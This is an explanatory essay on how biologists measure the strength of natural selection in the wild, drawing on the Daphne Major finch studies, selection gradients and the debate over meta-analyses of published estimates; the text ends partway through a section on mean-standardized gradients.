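# How Strong Natural Selection Is in Wild Populations, and What That Implies About Competition

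## How selection is measured in a wild population

Natural selection occurs when individuals with some traits survive or reproduce better than individuals with others. If birds with deep beaks outlive birds with shallow ones, selection favors deep beaks, and if the young inherit their parents' beak depth, the population's average beak deepens over the generations. Charles Darwin described the process in 1859 but never quantified it. *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) recounts that for about a century afterwards, most biologists thought selection in nature was too weak to observe directly. One early exception was Hermon Bumpus, who compared house sparrows that died in a winter storm with survivors and published the measurements in 1899. Biologists began measuring selection routinely only in the 1980s.

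The strength of selection affects how fast a population can adapt and how much room competition leaves for individuals that differ from the most successful form. Under strong selection on a trait, even small differences from that form greatly reduce survival or reproduction, so a population can carry more variation when selection is weak. Biologists express the strength of selection in several ways, and some of the later disagreements about it arose because they used different measures.

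### Rings, measurements and fates

To measure selection, a biologist needs to know the traits of many individuals and what happened to each one. Daphne Major, a Galápagos island of 0.34 square kilometers, is a good place to do this because a small team can keep track of most of its birds. Peter Grant, Rosemary Grant and their co-workers have ringed and measured finches there since 1973. They mainly study the medium ground finch (*Geospiza fortis*), which lives largely on seeds in the dry season, and compare it with the cactus finch (*Geospiza scandens*), which also lives on the island.

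*The classical case of character release* (Boag and Grant, 1984) describes the team's routine in the early years. They caught finches in mist nets, gave each bird its own combination of colored rings, weighed it, and measured its wing and several dimensions of its bill. They visited the island before, during and after each breeding season. On each visit they counted the seeds of every plant species in 50 randomly placed one-meter squares, took a census of the whole island, and recorded at least a hundred observations of what ringed birds were eating. The seed counts later proved as useful as the bird measurements because they provided evidence about why some birds had died. *Systematics and micro-evolution* (Grant, 1992) reports that from 1976 the team also found almost every nest, ringed the nestlings and identified the parents by observation. The team could then compare offspring with parents.

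Almost no rain fell between March 1976 and January 1978. Of the 640 ringed medium ground finches alive at the start of that period, 97 were alive at the end. The finches depleted the small seeds, and what remained in moderate abundance were large, hard seeds that big birds with deep beaks could crack. Peter Boag and Peter Grant reported the episode in 1981 (abstract in Grant 2002, *Selected Abstracts*) and called the selection intensities "the highest yet recorded for a vertebrate population."

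### Relative fitness and the selection differential

To compare a catastrophic year with a mild one, biologists convert each individual's success into relative fitness, which is its survival or reproduction divided by the population average, so that the average becomes 1. In the drought, birds that lived scored 1 for survival and birds that died scored 0, for an average of 97/640, or about 0.15. Dividing by that average gives each survivor a relative fitness of about 6.6 and leaves the birds that died at 0.

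Survival through one drought is only a fitness component, meaning one part of fitness (such as survival, fecundity or mating success) that researchers measure in place of the whole. They usually have to do this because, according to Svensson's *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (2023), records of lifetime reproduction exist for only a limited number of species, usually long-lived vertebrates that researchers can mark and follow. Most studies compare survivors with non-survivors, or mated with unmated individuals, over a shorter period. This can mislead, because an advantage in one component may disappear over a whole life. Something like this seems to have happened on Daphne. Grant and Grant's *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002) cites their earlier work, which found that size and beak measurements had little influence on how many of a bird's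 offspring survived to breed.

The simplest measure of selection is the selection differential: the change in a trait's average within one generation caused by selection, including selection on correlated traits. For the finches it takes three steps. Average the beak depth of all birds alive before the drought, average the beak depth of the survivors (as measured before), and subtract the first from the second. Dividing the result by the standard deviation before selection puts it on a scale that allows comparison between beaks, body weights and flowering dates. (The standard deviation, or SD, is the usual measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of individuals lie within one SD of the average.)

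A more general formula does the same work when success comes in degrees, as with the number of offspring. Write z for an individual's trait and w for its relative fitness. The average after selection weights each individual by its success, so the differential is

s = average(wz) − average(z) = cov(w, z),

where cov stands for covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The second equality holds because relative fitness averages 1. If success has nothing to do with the trait, the covariance is zero and the average stays put, however many individuals die.

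In the drought, the standardized differential was 0.60 for beak depth and 0.62 for body weight. If beak depths followed a bell curve, the average survivor had a deeper beak than roughly 73 percent of the birds alive beforehand. Both differentials are very large, but the death rate would have allowed larger ones. If the drought had spared only the 15 percent of birds with the deepest beaks, the differential for beak depth would have been about 1.55. The actual figure was about two fifths of that, so even in an episode famous for its severity, many deaths had to do with something other than beak depth. In everyday units, Grant puts the increase in average beak depth at about 5 percent.

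### Why several traits go into one regression

A trait's selection differential alone doesn't show whether selection acted on that trait or on a correlated one. All the measured traits of the finches on Daphne correlate positively, so a bird with a deep beak tends also to have a wide beak and a heavy body. If a drought killed birds purely for having shallow beaks, the survivors would also be heavier and wider-beaked, and every trait would show a positive differential.

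Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, supplied the remedy that most field studies have used since. Russell Lande was a theorist who had brought the mathematics of plant and animal breeding into evolutionary biology, and Stevan Arnold was a field biologist who worked on reptiles and amphibians. They proposed fitting a regression of relative fitness on the traits. For one trait it reads

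w = a + βz + (γ/2)z² + e.

Here z is the individual's trait value minus the population average, usually in standard deviations, a is the intercept, and e is the part of the individual's fitness that the trait does not account for.

β is the selection gradient, the slope of relative fitness on the trait. When z is in SDs it is a variance-standardized gradient, and a value of 0.2 means that an individual one SD above average has a relative fitness about 0.2 higher, or 20 percent of the population average. A positive or negative β indicates directional selection, which favors larger values of a trait or smaller ones. With a single trait in SD units, β and the standardized differential are the same number.

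γ is the quadratic gradient, the curvature of relative fitness around the trait average. It is negative under stabilizing selection, which favors an intermediate value over both extremes. Daphne offered an early instance of each form. In 1974, Grant reports, surviving medium ground finches had longer bill tips than those that died, which is directional selection, while surviving cactus finches varied less in weight and beak depth than those that died, which is stabilizing selection.

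A negative γ does not by itself prove stabilizing selection. The fitted curve peaks at z = −β/γ, so with β = 0.2 and γ = −0.1 the peak lies two SDs above the average. Nearly the whole population would then be on the rising side of the curve, and selection would in practice be directional. The size of γ can also be misreported, because ordinary statistical software gives the coefficient on z², which is half of γ, and researchers have to double it. Kingsolver and colleagues note that many published values are too small by a factor of two.

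With several traits the equation gains a slope and a squared term for each, plus products of pairs. Each β then acquires its full meaning: the slope of relative fitness on that trait, with the other measured traits held constant. The link between differentials and gradients is easy to see with two traits in SD units and a correlation r between them:

s₁ = β₁ + rβ₂ and s₂ = β₂ + rβ₁.

Suppose r is 0.7, the first trait has a gradient of 0.4 and the second has a gradient of zero. The second trait's average will still rise by 0.28 SD because it is correlated with the first. Someone who measured only the second trait would wrongly attribute the rise to direct selection on it.

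Trevor Price and colleagues applied the method to the finch drought data in 1984 and found a sharper case than this invented one. Selection acted directly to increase body weight and beak depth, but did not act directly on beak length. It acted directly to decrease beak width, even though the differential for width was +0.49. The survivors had wide beaks because wide beaks come with deep beaks and heavy bodies, but among birds equal in the other measurements, those with narrower beaks did better. The hard-seed explanation accounts for the selection on depth but, as Grant concedes, not for every target of selection that the regression revealed.

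Lande and Arnold's own examples were similar. They reanalyzed Bumpus's sparrows and analyzed shield bugs that Arnold had collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. In the bugs, Svensson reports, the gradient was −0.74 for wing length and +0.58 for the thorax, two traits that tend to be large or small together. The sparrows' size gradients ranged from −0.27 to −0.52, favoring smaller birds. Such values surprised many biologists at a time when the neutral theory, which attributes most genetic change at the molecular level to chance, had made them skeptical of pervasive selection.

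A regression can control only for what researchers measured, which is a real limitation. An animal that grew up in a good patch may be both large and fertile, so size will have a positive gradient even if it has no effect on fertility. Kingsolver and colleagues suspect that this inflates many estimates for body size. Grant thinks observational studies can only suggest the causes of selection, and that testing them takes experiments. On Daphne, the seed counts and feeding records make the causal explanation more credible than the bird measurements alone would.

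### From selection to evolution

Everything described so far happens within one generation. Lande and Arnold write at the start of their paper that selection acts on bodies and behavior whatever their genetic basis, but the evolutionary response, the genetic change from one generation to the next, depends on genetic variation. A drought can kill every small bird on an island without making the next generation any larger, if those birds were small only because they had been badly fed as chicks.

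The breeder's equation connects the two stages:

R = h² × S.

In the equation R = h²S, S is the selection differential, R is the change in the trait's average from the parents' generation before selection to their offspring, and h² is the heritability, the share of the trait's variance due to additive genetic differences. The effects of additive differences sum, so offspring on average resemble the midpoint of their parents. If survivors average 0.2 standard deviations above the original population and heritability is 0.5, the next generation shifts by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations. The other half of the survivors' advantage came from causes that they do not pass on in this way.

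In 1983 Boag estimated heritability in the medium ground finch by plotting the measurements of 82 grown offspring against the averages of their parents, 39 pairs in all. The slope of the plot is an estimate of heritability. His estimates were high, from 0.65 for bill length to 0.91 for weight. After later work corrected for chicks whose real father was not the male at the nest, the Grants gave a range of 0.5 to 0.9.

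Boag combined the body measurements into a single index of size with a heritability of 0.75. From this and the selection on the index during the drought, he predicted a response of 0.40 SD. The generation that hatched in 1978 averaged 0.36 SD above the population before the drought. For beak depth, Grant compares the 5 percent increase among survivors with an evolutionary change of about 4 percent. The agreement is close, though the equation is less accurate for individual traits. In a 1995 paper, the Grants compared the responses to this drought and to a later episode and found some large discrepancies for individual traits, which they traced partly to growing conditions. If parents and offspring grow up on different diets, part of the difference between the generations is environmental, and the measured response is wrong by that amount. Selection on the young birds before anyone measured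 them may also have contributed.

Grant estimated how much repeated selection of this strength it would take to turn one finch species into another. Ground finch species that live together differ by at least 15 percent in some beak dimension, so about four droughts like that of 1977, each changing beak depth by 4 percent in the same direction, would produce a difference that large. A calculation that includes several traits and the genetic correlations among them gives a larger number, about 20 such episodes to turn a medium ground finch into a large ground finch (*Geospiza magnirostris*). At one episode a century, that would take 2,000 years. Turning a medium ground finch into a cactus finch, which differs from it more in proportions than in size, would take about 13,000 years. Grant admits that he ignored complications that make the accuracy of these figures doubtful, but both periods are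 very short by geological standards.

Selection as harsh as the drought's cannot continue year after year, because a population will die out if selection kills more individuals than reproduction replaces. Lande and Arnold had already seen this problem. They suggested that most directional selection happens in a few short periods of high mortality, with weak selection or none in between, which lets the population recover. The later record from Daphne is one of the few long enough to test that suggestion.

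### The reversal, and thirty years on one island

A milder dry spell in 1981–82 again favored large birds. The El Niño of 1982–83, a periodic warming of the Pacific, then brought the islands 1,359 millimeters of rain, ten times the previous recorded maximum for a wet season. Gibbs and Grant (1987), in *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches*, found that the total mass of seeds rose about tenfold and that the share of small seeds rose from 20 percent to more than 80 percent at the peak. Some finches bred as many as eight times. When dry conditions returned, from mid-1984 to the end of 1985, the food supply was different, and small birds survived better than large ones.

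Grant gives the medium ground finch's standardized selection differentials for the three episodes. Asterisks mark values he could not distinguish statistically from zero.

| Episode | Birds measured | Share that died | Bill depth | Bill width | Bill length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–77 | 640 | 85% | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 1981–82 | 197 | 35% | 0.12 | 0.08* | 0.13 | 0.15 |
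| 1984–85 | 496 | 64% | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.09* | −0.18 |

The asterisks relate to sampling error, the scatter in estimates that arises because only some individuals are measured. If N birds enter an episode, a share p of them survives, and survival is unrelated to size, the survivors' average size will still differ from the original average by chance, typically by about √((1 − p)/(pN)) SD. For 1981–82 this is 0.05 SD, so chance could easily produce a differential of 0.08. For 1976–77 it is 0.09 SD, which is too small to explain a differential of 0.60. Many field studies have smaller samples than any of these three, so chance differences in them are larger.

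The population evolved back toward smaller size after 1985. Selection lowered the averages by 2 to 3 percent, and the generation that hatched in 1987 was smaller than the 1984 population by a similar amount. The regression again showed direct selection for narrower beaks, as it had for the 1977 drought, even though average width rose during the drought and fell during the reversal.

By 2002 the Grants had annual samples spanning 30 years for the medium ground finch and the cactus finch. They summarized the measurements as three composite traits, body size, beak size and beak shape. Selection on body size was statistically significant by their strict threshold in 8 of 25 years in the medium ground finch and 8 of 22 in the cactus finch, or roughly once per generation. They regard these as minimum counts because they would have missed weaker selection. In the medium ground finch, selection favored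 large and small size equally often. In the cactus finch, it repeatedly favored large bodies and never favored small beaks. Selection continued in the same direction for up to three years at a time.

Most of this selection was mild. The differentials were usually below 0.15 SD and rarely above 0.50, with medians between 0.03 and 0.06. The drought value for beak depth is ten to twenty times those medians. Lande and Arnold's guess about short bursts therefore holds up fairly well here, although detectable selection was not limited to the three dramatic episodes.

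Short-term prediction also worked. Across ten cases of selection on beak size or shape, the product of heritability and the selection differential had a correlation of 0.83 with the observed response. Prediction over decades failed because nobody in 1973 could have foreseen the droughts and the El Niño. The Grants conclude that the state of both populations in 2001 could not have been predicted from their state at the start. Measuring medium ground finches only in those two years would have shown no difference in average beak size and missed the rise and fall in between.

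The cactus finch is the harder case for predicting evolution from measured selection. Selection kept favoring large bodies, yet over the 30 years the birds became smaller and their beaks blunter. Much of the change in beak shape came from interbreeding. After 1983, cactus finches occasionally mated with medium ground finches. The hybrids and their descendants, which were smaller and had blunter beaks, then bred with cactus finches. The shift in beak shape shrank when the Grants removed known hybrids from the samples, and selection accounted for only a minor part of the change.

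*Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches* (Grant and Grant 2006) describes how competition between species also affected beak size on Daphne. Little happened for 22 years after the large ground finch settled on the island. Then the two species together severely depleted the food supply, and the medium ground finch evolved a smaller beak, less like that of its bigger competitor. This was the strongest evolutionary response in 33 years of study. A food shortage in 1977, when the island had no established population of large ground finches, had favored big beaks instead.

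### From famous episodes to surveys

The 1977 drought deserves its place in textbooks, because few other studies recorded the selection, its probable cause and the response in the offspring. But it became famous because it was extreme, and its figure of 0.60 overstates the normal strength of selection in that population by an order of magnitude. Bumpus's sparrows and Arnold's bugs may be unrepresentative for the same reason, since both samples exist because a storm had just killed a large number of animals. Years with little selection on traits such as beaks or wings attract fewer papers.

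The sensible response is to collect every estimate that meets a fixed standard and look at the whole distribution. John Endler made the first attempt in his 1986 book *Natural Selection in the Wild*. He relied on studies published by the early 1980s, before Lande and Arnold's regression had spread, so gradients were scarce. Over the next 25 years the number of estimates grew more than tenfold, and by 2012 Kingsolver and colleagues could cite more than 4,500 from over 140 field studies. Even a collection of that size includes only populations that someone chose to study. It also mixes samples of many hundreds of animals with samples of a few dozen, and sampling error can push the estimates from the small samples far from zero in either direction.

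## The 2001 survey that found selection mostly weak

Fifteen years after Endler's book, Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001) repeated his survey with much more data in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*. They searched the literature from 1984, the year after Lande and Arnold published their regression, through 1997. They included studies that measured a quantitative trait (a length, a weight, a flowering date) in a population living in the field, relied on natural variation in that trait, and reported a standardized gradient or differential. These rules excluded experiments in which researchers altered the trait themselves, used special genetic lines or controlled the growing conditions. In their 2012 review, Kingsolver and colleagues concede that such criteria exclude many excellent studies. Experiments are the better test of what causes selection, but they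 can push a trait beyond its natural range, and the survey was meant to measure how strongly selection acts on the differences that exist in natural populations.

The survey compiled more than 2,500 estimates from 63 studies of 62 species. Of these, 993 were directional selection gradients, and most of the later argument concerns them. The rest were differentials and quadratic gradients. The quadratic gradients were also small, with a median absolute value of 0.10. More than 80 percent of the estimates concerned morphology, the size and shape of bodies and their parts, while only 14 of the 993 directional gradients concerned behavior. Most studies had no replication. The median sample was 134 individuals, about a fifth of the number of ringed finches alive on Daphne before the drought.

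The sign of a gradient often depends on an arbitrary choice of how to measure the trait. Selection for fast development, for example, gives a positive gradient on development rate and a negative one on development time. Kingsolver and colleagues therefore used absolute values to compare strengths. The median was 0.16. The values followed a roughly exponential distribution, which means that they were most common near zero and their frequency fell by a constant proportion with each equal increase in value. An exponential distribution with that median puts a quarter of the gradients above 0.32 and an eighth above 0.48, and in the survey 13 percent exceeded 0.5. Only 25 percent of the gradients differed significantly from zero when tested individually.

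Kingsolver and colleagues concluded that strong directional selection was uncommon. Whether 0.16 is weak depends on the time scale. Within one generation, an animal one SD above the average would have a relative fitness of 1.16 and an animal one SD below it 0.84, so plenty of the less favored animals still survive or breed. Over many generations, selection of about this strength can have large effects. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, point out that at the survey's median differential of 0.13, a perfectly heritable trait with no genetic correlations to other traits would move 13 SDs in 100 generations, which they consider fairly strong. At a more realistic heritability of 0.5, the shift would still be 6.5 SDs, far outside the original range. Similarly, if a lineage breeds true and its total fitness stays 16 percent below the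 average in every generation, its share of the population falls by more than four fifths in ten generations. Selection of this strength therefore leaves a lot of room for variation in the short run, but much less if it keeps the same direction.

The Grants' selection differentials for the finches on Daphne, which cover 30 years and include the quiet ones, had medians between 0.03 and 0.06, a quarter to a half of the survey's 0.13. Daphne's finches may experience milder selection than most study animals, and the Grants used composite traits, which are not quite comparable with single measurements. But the preference for publishing eventful years and the errors in small samples could also have raised the survey's figure. Most criticism of the survey has concerned those two problems.

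### Survival, fecundity and mating success

The strength of selection differed among fitness components, with a median absolute gradient of 0.09 for survival, 0.16 for fecundity (the number of eggs, seeds or young) and 0.18 for mating success. A one-SD difference in a trait therefore typically changed relative survival about half as much as relative mating success.

Part of that gap could be a statistical effect. In many species a few males get most of the matings, and when success varies so much between individuals, estimates of selection scatter more widely. Kingsolver and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a larger database and a model that allowed for sampling error. Selection through survival was still weaker than selection through fecundity or mating, so the difference is probably real. Only 47 of the 1,341 gradients in that comparison covered total fitness, and the rest each described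 one component. When Kingsolver and Sarah Diamond looked at studies that had measured selection on the same trait through more than one component, they detected trade-offs between components for body size but not for most other traits.

In a companion paper, *Strength and tempo of directional selection in the wild*, Hoekstra, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001) examined whether the strength of selection varied with the length of the period over which researchers measured it. Gradients for survival were typically larger when measured over days than over months or years, but the length of the period made no difference for mating success.

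The result for survival has at least two possible explanations. Most of the short studies may have followed dramatic events, as Bumpus's did. Or Lande and Arnold may have been right that selection comes in short bursts. Over a longer period, deaths from unrelated causes would dilute the effect of these bursts, and later episodes would sometimes reverse it. A comparison across different species and studies can't easily separate these explanations.

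The survey's median gradient of 0.16 is not a rate per generation, because each gradient covers whatever period the researcher chose. A bird that lives through five winters goes through five episodes of selection on survival. Their effects add up if all five favor large size and largely cancel if the favored size alternates. The figure of 13 SDs in 100 generations assumes that each differential captures a whole generation's selection, which was not true for most of the studies.

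Kingsolver and colleagues also compared gradients with differentials to see how much of the selection on a trait comes from its correlations with other measured traits. The two were similar in size for most traits, so indirect selection was usually modest. The 1977 drought was unusual because the finches' beak width increased even though direct selection favored narrower beaks. But researchers who know that strongly correlated traits cause problems in a regression tend to avoid measuring them together, so the survey may understate how common such cases are.

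### Why small samples make selection look stronger

An estimated gradient is the true gradient plus an error. Errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so the signed estimates are right on average, but their absolute values are not. Suppose a trait has no effect on fitness and many teams measure selection on it. About half will report a small positive gradient and half a small negative one. The average of these estimates is close to zero, but once the minus signs are gone every error counts as selection. For errors that follow a bell curve, the average absolute estimate is

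average |b| = SE × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × SE,

where b is the estimate and SE is its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error.

For a single trait under weak selection, the standard error of the estimated strength of selection is roughly the standard deviation of relative fitness divided by the square root of the sample size. That standard deviation is 1 when, for example, half the animals in a study die. With the survey's median sample of 134, the standard error is then about 0.09. If every study had this standard error and measured a trait under no selection, the average absolute estimate would still be about 0.07.

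The effect shrinks as true selection gets stronger, because errors then rarely change the sign of the estimate. The table gives the expected average for several true gradients, again assuming that relative fitness has an SD of 1.

| True gradient | Average absolute estimate, 134 individuals | Average absolute estimate, 1,000 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
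| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Sampling error inflates the average size of the weakest selection gradients but hardly affects the average for strong ones. Its main effect on a collection of estimates is to make traits under almost no selection seem rarer than they are.

On these figures, sampling error alone could not have produced the survey's median. But a standard error of 0.09 is optimistic. Relative fitness varies more when few individuals succeed, and in the Daphne drought, when 15 percent survived, its SD was about 2.4. With the same mortality, a study of 134 birds would have a standard error of 0.20, and an unselected trait would show an average absolute gradient of 0.16 by chance. A correlation of 0.7 between two traits would also raise the standard errors of both gradients by about 40 percent, because few animals would be large in one trait and small in the other, and such animals help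 to separate the two effects.

The survey's results suggest that standard errors were often well above 0.09. A gradient is conventionally considered significant if it exceeds about twice its standard error. If every standard error had been 0.09, every gradient beyond about 0.17 would have been significant, which is nearly half of an exponential distribution with a median of 0.16. Only a quarter of the gradients were significant. The top quarter of that distribution starts at 0.32, which implies a typical standard error of about 0.16. This is a rough calculation, since standard errors differ from study to study. With a standard error of 0.16, estimates for an unselected trait would average 0.13 in absolute value, compared with about 0.23 for the survey's distribution. Sampling error on that scale can't explain the whole distribution, but it is too large to ignore.

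Selection also appeared weak in studies of more than 1,000 individuals, where most gradients lay within 0.1 of zero. Comparing these with smaller studies is imperfect, because researchers can collect a thousand individuals of some species but not of others. Still, sampling error distorts the estimates from large samples least, and they suggest weaker selection than the overall median does.

### Statistical power and unpublished results

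Small samples also make real selection hard to detect. Power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result when selection is acting. Hersch and Phillips calculated power for 298 of the survey's differentials, about 40 percent of the total. These came from only 17 of the 63 studies, mainly because the others had not reported how much relative fitness varied.

Statistical power depends on the sample size and on the correlation between the trait and relative fitness, which equals the standardized differential divided by the SD of relative fitness. So a differential of 0.1 is easier to detect in a population where most individuals do about equally well than in one where a few leave nearly all the offspring. For beak depth in the 1977 drought, the differential was 0.60 and the SD of relative fitness was 2.4, which gives a correlation of about 0.25. Beak depth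 therefore accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in survival, the square of the correlation.

Hersch and Phillips took correlations of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.02 to represent strong, average and weak selection in the studies they reviewed. They found that studies of the usual size could often detect the first but mostly not the other two. Standard formulas for a correlation give an idea of the numbers, for a significance threshold of 5 percent:

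| Correlation between trait and fitness | Power with 134 individuals | Individuals needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 64% | about 190 |
| 0.12 | 28% | about 540 |
| 0.02 | 6% | about 19,600 |

The 28 percent chance of detecting selection of average strength is close to the 25 percent of gradients that were significant in the survey, so the many nonsignificant results are poor evidence that selection was absent. For weak selection, the chance of detection is barely above the 5 percent rate of false positives. Hersch and Phillips recommend samples of at least several hundred, but admit that researchers may never be able to run studies large enough to detect some weak but biologically important selection. Their calculations assumed that fitness follows a bell curve. The chance of detection was even lower when they simulated survival data, in which each animal either lives or dies.

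Low power does the most damage when publication depends on the result. If researchers don't submit nonsignificant results, or journals reject them, the small studies that get published are those in which selection was unusually strong or looked strong by chance. Hersch and Phillips simulated this using studies with five traits each, about the average in the survey, and drew the true gradients at random from a bell curve fitted to the published estimates. They kept a study only if at least one of its five gradients came out significant. Among these studies, the median gradient fell as the sample size rose, as it does in the real survey. In the worst cases, where samples were small and the traits explained little of the variation in fitness, the median was at least ten times too high.

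This happened even though the filter was lenient. With five independent tests at the 5 percent level, a study in which no trait is under selection has a 23 percent chance of at least one significant result. A real scientist who found one significant gradient out of five would probably write the paper.

The simulation shows what publication bias could do, but not how much of it there was. Sampling error alone makes estimates from small studies larger in absolute value, so the decline with sample size would appear even if every study were published. The simulated "true" gradients also came from published estimates, which already contain sampling error. However, the bell curve was too narrow for the survey's extremes, since it puts only about 1 percent of gradients beyond 0.5. Hersch and Phillips say that selection may be weaker than biologists assume, but that the data could not confirm it.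 In 2012, Kingsolver and colleagues saw signs of publication bias in plots of the estimates, especially for quadratic selection, and noted that statisticians disagree about whether the available methods can correct for it.

### The dispute over the correction

Knapczyk and Conner (2007), in *Estimates of the Average Strength of Natural Selection Are Not Inflated by Sampling Error or Publication Bias*, concluded instead that sampling error had not inflated the average in the 2001 survey. They drew progressively smaller subsamples from large data sets on traits and fitness and recorded how the scatter of the gradients grew. They reached their conclusion because the survey's estimates did not follow the same relationship with sample size. They also found a shortage of weak estimates only among very small studies, and an excess of weak estimates in larger studies made up for it.

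Their result is a reasonable warning against blaming everything on small samples, but the test is limited because sample size is an imperfect guide to sampling error, which also depends on how much fitness varies and how closely the traits correlate. The 640 finches in the drought gave a standard error of about 0.09, the same as 134 animals would give in a population where half survive. A collection that mixes such cases can contain a lot of sampling error without showing a clear relationship between scatter and sample size. The claim in the title also faces a mathematical objection, because random error never lowers the expected absolute value of an estimate and raises it noticeably when selection is weak. The size of this inflation is an open question.

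Michael Morrissey took up that question in 2016, in *Meta-analysis of magnitudes, differences and variation in evolutionary parameters*. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Morrissey criticized what he called informal meta-analysis, which summarizes published estimates without allowing for the error in each one. His alternative treats each published gradient as a true value plus an error, and uses the reported standard error as the likely size of that error. The model estimates the average and the variance of the true gradients. It gets the variance by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the published estimates. The average absolute value then follows from this distribution.

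How much this lowers the estimate depends on the standard errors. Assuming the survey's exponential distribution is accurate, sampling error accounts for about 8 percent of the average squared gradient if the typical standard error was 0.09, about 24 percent if it was 0.16, and about 38 percent if it was 0.20. The 2001 median could therefore be slightly or far too high, and the sample sizes alone aren't enough to tell which.

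Morrissey concluded that selection is weaker on average than the surveys had suggested. He also said that the 2012 review's corrected figures contained a mathematical error. Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues (2016) replied in *Errors in meta‐analyses of selection*. They agreed that a meta-analysis should account for sampling error, but said they were surprised that he had returned to the 2001 survey when they had already published such an analysis of a much larger database. In that analysis, correcting for sampling error had substantially lowered the estimated average strength of selection but had barely changed the differences among types of traits and among fitness components.

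Kingsolver and colleagues have the better case on the alleged error. Morrissey relied on a chart in the 2012 paper that shows "corrected" and "uncorrected" values, and took the difference between them to be the effect of including standard errors. But the uncorrected values were the peaks of the raw distributions, and the corrected ones came from a model that also accounted for similarities among estimates from the same study or species. In a distribution concentrated near zero, the peak lies far below the average, so the chart can't show how much the correction lowers the average. The chart's labels made this mistake easy to make. The two teams' corrected averages still differ, and Kingsolver and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the data or the models.

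More than half of the published gradients have no standard error, and Morrissey's reanalysis appeared to leave these out. Kingsolver and colleagues also objected that this wastes hard-won data and could bias the result. The objection has some force, but the formal model in their own 2012 analysis used only the 1,396 gradients (49 percent) that had standard errors. They suggest estimating the missing standard errors, for instance from sample sizes. That would be better than treating all estimates as exact, but the predicted errors would be too small for studies with very uneven reproductive success or strongly correlated traits.

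Biologists still use the published estimates for other purposes. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (December 2025) describes simulations of how fast populations can adapt, with strengths of selection drawn from a curve fitted to 2,720 published coefficients. The fit used only coefficients above zero. This has much the same effect as taking absolute values, because about half the estimates for an unselected trait will be positive by chance, and the fit treats all of those as selection.

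### Whether the average matters

Ryan Calsbeek and Mark McPeek accepted Morrissey's downward revision without much surprise, given the small samples in most studies. In *On the utility of meta-analyses in the study of natural selection*, also from 2016, they add that even the best corrected figures are probably too high, because a model like Morrissey's can allow for error in published estimates but can't account for studies that researchers never submitted or journals rejected. The figure of 0.16 is therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to the normal strength of selection on a trait, at least when selection is measured in standard deviations, a scale some biologists object to altogether.

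They mainly object that an average strength of selection may not be worth knowing. They argue that any estimate applies to one population during one period, and that the survey was valuable because it showed the range of values that selection can take. They also doubt that the estimates are similar enough to combine, since the estimates cover many kinds of traits and many substitutes for fitness. When they simulated populations of 1,000 individuals and varied only how much the trait differed among individuals at the start, the scatter of their estimates changed.

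Calsbeek and McPeek illustrate the point with an experiment that Calsbeek and Robert Cox published in 2010, which manipulated whole-island populations of lizards to test whether predators or competition affected selection more. The strength of selection varied with population density, their measure of competition, but not with the intensity of predation. Selection for large bodies and running stamina tended to be strong on crowded islands, but was weak and slightly in the opposite direction on sparsely populated ones. Averaging the gradients across the islands gives roughly zero, which hides the effect of density.

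This argument works well against averaging signed gradients but less well against the 2001 survey, which used absolute values and would have counted the strong selection on the crowded islands as strong. The survey is still useful for estimating how much selection a typical trait experiences. But it can't explain why one population has a value of 0.02 and another 0.5, because few of its studies measured the cause of selection as well as its strength. The lizard experiment measured both, and selection on the same traits was stronger on islands where the lizards had more competitors.

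## The 2004 survey that found selection strong on another scale

Three years after the first large survey reported that selection was mostly weak, Hereford, Hansen and Houle (2004), biologists at Florida State University, used the same kind of data to argue that it looked very strong. In *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection*, they objected to measuring selection per standard deviation of the trait, as nearly everyone had done. They argued that a gradient in this unit mixes the steepness of selection with the variability of the population and offers no benchmark for "strong".

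### A unit that changes with the population

Suppose that in two populations each extra unit of a trait adds 0.1 to relative fitness. The trait's additive genetic variance is 10 in the first population and 5 in the second, and the rest of its variance is 10 in both. The standard deviations are then √20 and √15, or about 4.5 and 3.9, so the gradients per standard deviation are 0.45 and 0.39. Selection seems stronger in the first population, although an extra unit adds the same amount to relative fitness in both.

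The raw slope measures selection separately from variation. Multiplied by the additive variance, it predicts an evolutionary change of 1 unit per generation in the first population and 0.5 in the second, a difference due entirely to genetic variation. Environmental variation can also make selection look stronger. If the additive variances were equal but one population lived in a patchier habitat, its members would differ more and its gradient per SD would be larger, even though the slope and the capacity to evolve were the same in both populations.

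*Measurement and Meaning in Biology* (2011), which Houle co-wrote, compares such units to a rubber ruler. It also criticizes the 2001 survey for calling a gradient of 0.16 "rather modest" and gradients above 0.5 "very strong" without giving a criterion for either. The survey's main evidence was that estimates clustered near zero. This shows that most estimates are much smaller than the extreme ones, but all of them could still be large by some other standard.

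### The mean-standardized gradient

Hereford and colleagues preferred to divide by the trait's average. The mean-standardized gradient is the gradient per proportional change in the trait:

β_m = z̄ × β,

where β is the raw slope of relative fitness per unit of the trait and z̄ is the trait's average. If β_m is 0.4, an individual 10 percent larger than average has a relative fitness about 0.04 higher.

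This scale has a natural benchmark because the gradient for fitness itself equals 1. If parents in a population raise four young on average, relative fitness is the number of young divided by four. Each extra young then adds 0.25, and multiplying 0.25 by the average of four gives 1. The average cancels this way in any population. On the SD scale, the gradient for fitness equals the SD of relative fitness, which varies from case to case.

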